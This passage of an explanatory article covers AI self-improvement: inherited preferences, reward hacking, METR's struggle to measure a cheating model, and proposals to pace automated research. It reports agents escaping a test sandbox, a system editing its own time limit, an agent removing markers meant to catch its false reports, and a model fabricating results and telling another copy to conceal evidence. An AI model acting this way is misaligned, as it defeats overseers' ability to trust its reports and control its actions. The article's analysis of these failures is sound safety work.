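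For the third step, there is much better evidence that models inherit mistakes than that they inherit aims. Protein models trained on AlphaFold's structures, for example, seem to have inherited the structures' unnaturally regular geometry. The best-known experiment on preferences is *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues. They made a language model prefer owls and had it write lists containing only numbers. Another copy of the same original model, trained on those lists, also came to prefer owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built from different original models, so a company that trains each generation from scratch may avoid it. It remains conjecture that a harmful aim would survive several generations of models and each one's safety training.

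Safeguards have already failed to contain AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes this as an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The economic damage was minimal, but Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

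That is a forecast, and even damage on that scale would be far from extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an extinction scenario must also explain why nobody could intervene, adapt or survive anywhere. They describe the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can understand, monitor and stop. A growing gap doesn't prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have been stronger than needed, but a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe.

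### Systems that improve the score instead of the work

A system that learns from a score may find a way to raise it without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases of AI systems surprising the people who built or studied them, many involving loopholes. They argue that the same kind of search produces both discoveries and exploits. AlphaGo's move 37 was a discovery, while a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cupboards. In both cases, a developer would see an unexpected method with a high score, so somebody has to find out what the system did.

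Sakana AI reported an early example in 2024. When its experiments ran past the time limit that its developers had set, The AI Scientist tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The case is mild because the edit was easy to see and a limit that the system couldn't change would have prevented it. But it shows that a research system may try to edit the code that restricts it.

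The Darwin Gödel Machine went further by disabling a check for faked tool output. Its agents sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output, such as test results, without using the tool. The researchers asked the system to fix this. They had the software add markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. An agent that imitated such a record would copy the markers into its own text, where a program could detect them.

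Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding false reports and using their tools. One reached 1.67 legitimately, after an ancestor had improved the records of tool use. Another scored highly by removing the markers that a program used to detect false reports, so its own false reports went undetected. Its instructions had said not to change the markers, and *Darwin Godel Machine* acknowledges that this agent hadn't solved the problem.

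In June 2026, cheating made it impossible to say how capable a leading model was. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and it calculated the horizon in three ways:

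| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving the attempts out doesn't solve the problem, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

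OpenAI's own report on the model, quoted by R&D World, mentions "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Fabricated results threaten the discovery loop more directly than an inflated benchmark score does, because another system could train on them or cite them.

A pass or fail mark hides much of this behaviour. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) therefore examines the full record of what an agent did to classify passes it didn't earn. Some agents copied a reference solution or wrote a program that returned the right answers only for the test's exact inputs. Others weakened the tests, or ran only the tests that avoided the known failures after seeing the full set fail.

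### How training spreads an exploit

A flawed test gives wrong scores when people use it to compare finished models. If they also use it to select training data, its mistakes shape the next model. Even when a verifier is accurate, most of the results it accepts can be wrong if correct results are rare, and a system that learns which wrong results pass will produce more of them.

Suppose a model uses an exploit in 1% of its attempts at a set of problems, and the exploit always passes. In the other 99% it works honestly and succeeds a tenth of the time. Developers train the next model on everything that passed, and it uses the exploit as often as the exploit appeared in that data. Its honest work gets no better. The first four models would give these results:

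| Model | Attempts that use the exploit | Attempts that pass | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 11% | 9.9% |
| Second | 9% | 18% | 9.1% |
| Third | 50% | 55% | 5.0% |
| Fourth | 91% | 92% | 0.9% |

The pass rate alone would suggest rapid self-improvement, since it rises from 11% to 92%, but the share of problems actually solved falls by about nine-tenths.

In each round, the ratio of exploits to honest attempts grows by a factor of

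pass rate of the exploit / pass rate of honest work

Here the factor is 10. On easier problems, where honest work succeeds half the time, it would be 2. On research problems where honest work succeeds once in 100 attempts, it would be 100, and the exploit would make up about half of all attempts after one round. Exploits therefore spread fastest on the hard problems that a discovery loop is supposed to solve.

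Real training differs from this example because honest work usually improves too, and developers look for exploits. In the example's first round, about 9% of the accepted results are exploits, so a developer who carefully read 50 accepted results would almost certainly find one. Tests hidden from the system also help. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a popular review, reports that they reduced reward hacking in AIDE² but didn't eliminate it.

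If developers catch and punish only some exploits, training may replace obvious cheating with cheating that is harder to detect, because the exploits they miss still earn the reward. This is why METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught several kinds of misconduct, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence, so METR thinks the monitoring would probably catch more dangerous behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI tries to reduce this risk by not penalising the model during training for what it writes in its step-by-step reasoning.

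### What people still do

People still have four jobs even in the most automated systems:

- **Choosing goals.** OpenAI says that people set the research priorities for its automated research intern. Weco AI chose the tasks on which AIDE² improved its agents.
- **Supplying verifiers.** AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator from its user, and Organon can't change the official evaluator for its problem.
- **Approving results.** Google's engineers checked AlphaEvolve's circuit before accepting it, and people at OpenAI decided to publish its mathematics.
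- **Paying for computing.** A company decides how many chips an experiment may use, and it can stop the work by withdrawing them.

Building a leading model takes many other kinds of work. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* lists people who develop theory, write code, scale up small models, find new training data and check that the finished model is safe. Amodei said in November 2026 that AI couldn't yet build its successor without people, but might be able to soon.

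AI may take over these jobs gradually. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a Chinese proposal with five levels of self-improvement, from development led mostly by people to systems that improve how they improve themselves. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, says there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. Human approval could also gradually become a formality. A person who approves every change after 15 seconds of review is still officially in charge, but would spot few serious mistakes in that time.

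Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to report to the government how much of this work they have automated. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* describes the wider dispute over whether people should eventually hand control to AI. Jan Leike of Anthropic denies that researchers silently agree on doing so. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Mowshowitz objects that this would need a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce.

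### Proposals to slow automated research

In a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They warned of "a real risk" that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The copy with 1,171 signatures includes those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't ask for a pause and that its signatories disagree with one another.

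The letter calls for coordination because a company that slowed down by itself would lose customers and staff while its competitors built much the same systems. If all the companies slowed down, they could all spend more time on safety. To agree on a slower pace, companies and countries would need some way to verify that the others were keeping to it.

Amodei went further in September, arguing that companies must slow down now. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show how a dangerous AI might behave. Researchers can study this in today's models, and he believes "an extra year or two" of such work could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would use the time to improve companies' internal security and operations, alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend), methods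 for seeing what happens inside a model, and testing.

He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law prevents this. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it can't overtake the US during a slowdown.

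In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After training a model more capable than any before it, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If a company finished such a model every four months, the 14-day wait would take up about a ninth of the time between models, and the proposed wait would take up half to three-quarters. Older models could keep doing the research during either wait.

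Some critics consider this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. He supposes that superhuman AI might be six model generations away once full self-improvement begins, so six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

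Enforcement is another weakness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports independent audits but suspects that an unwilling company could easily game the rules. He also says that outside evaluators haven't received the full access they were promised, because companies want to protect trade secrets.

### Doubts about the danger and the companies' motives

Other critics think the companies exaggerate what AI can do. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that it is "nonsense" to expect AI to start generating better and better AI by itself. He argues that a self-improving system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself thoroughly in the real world. AlphaEvolve has helped a little with training and hardware, but people ran both projects, and no system does everything Bentley lists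 on its own.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's argument that real-world testing slows AI down. A self-driving car has to encounter unusual situations on real roads before it can learn from them, and people may not want to take part in tests while it still makes mistakes. Like slow laboratory work, real-world testing would hold back medicine and transport more than AI research inside a data centre.

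These objections make a runaway loop less likely, but the danger doesn't require full autonomy. A company could lose track of what its systems are doing even if people still choose the goals and pay for the chips.

The companies also have commercial reasons to talk about the danger. A warning that AI may soon build itself advertises how powerful the product is, and a market leader benefits if its competitors slow down. When Anthropic called in June for the option to pause, the AI researcher Gary Marcus described it as "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of the company's expected share offering. David Sacks, a former adviser to Donald Trump, complained that Anthropic warned of catastrophe and then kept developing AI rapidly anyway.

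Anthropic has since delayed a model and adopted the 14-day wait, so "cost-free" is less convincing than it was in June. But Anthropic chose the terms itself, and outsiders can't easily tell how much either measure costs. Sacks's complaint still applies, because the company still builds the systems it warns about. Neither criticism shows that the warning is false, and many who signed the employees' letter work for Anthropic's competitors.

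### The cost of delay

Slowing AI down could also lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research organization, also list new cures among the benefits that a slowdown might postpone.

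Suppose a one-year delay would cause a million deaths because new treatments arrived later. Counting only the about 8 billion people alive today, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone who thinks the danger is substantial and that companies would use the year well could easily expect a reduction that large. The delay would cause a million deaths without any benefit in the view of someone who thinks the danger is negligible, or that a less careful developer would take the lead.

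Delaying new models by a year might hold up some treatments by only a few months, because scientists could keep using existing models and many treatments would still have to wait for laboratory work and clinical trials. The delay would matter most where a better idea is the only thing missing, as may have been the case with CRISPR.

Fist and Khan recommend preparing to slow down without committing to it yet. They favour measures that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. They think that with enough preparation, AI might even advance faster and spread more widely than it does today, with the risks of automated research under control.
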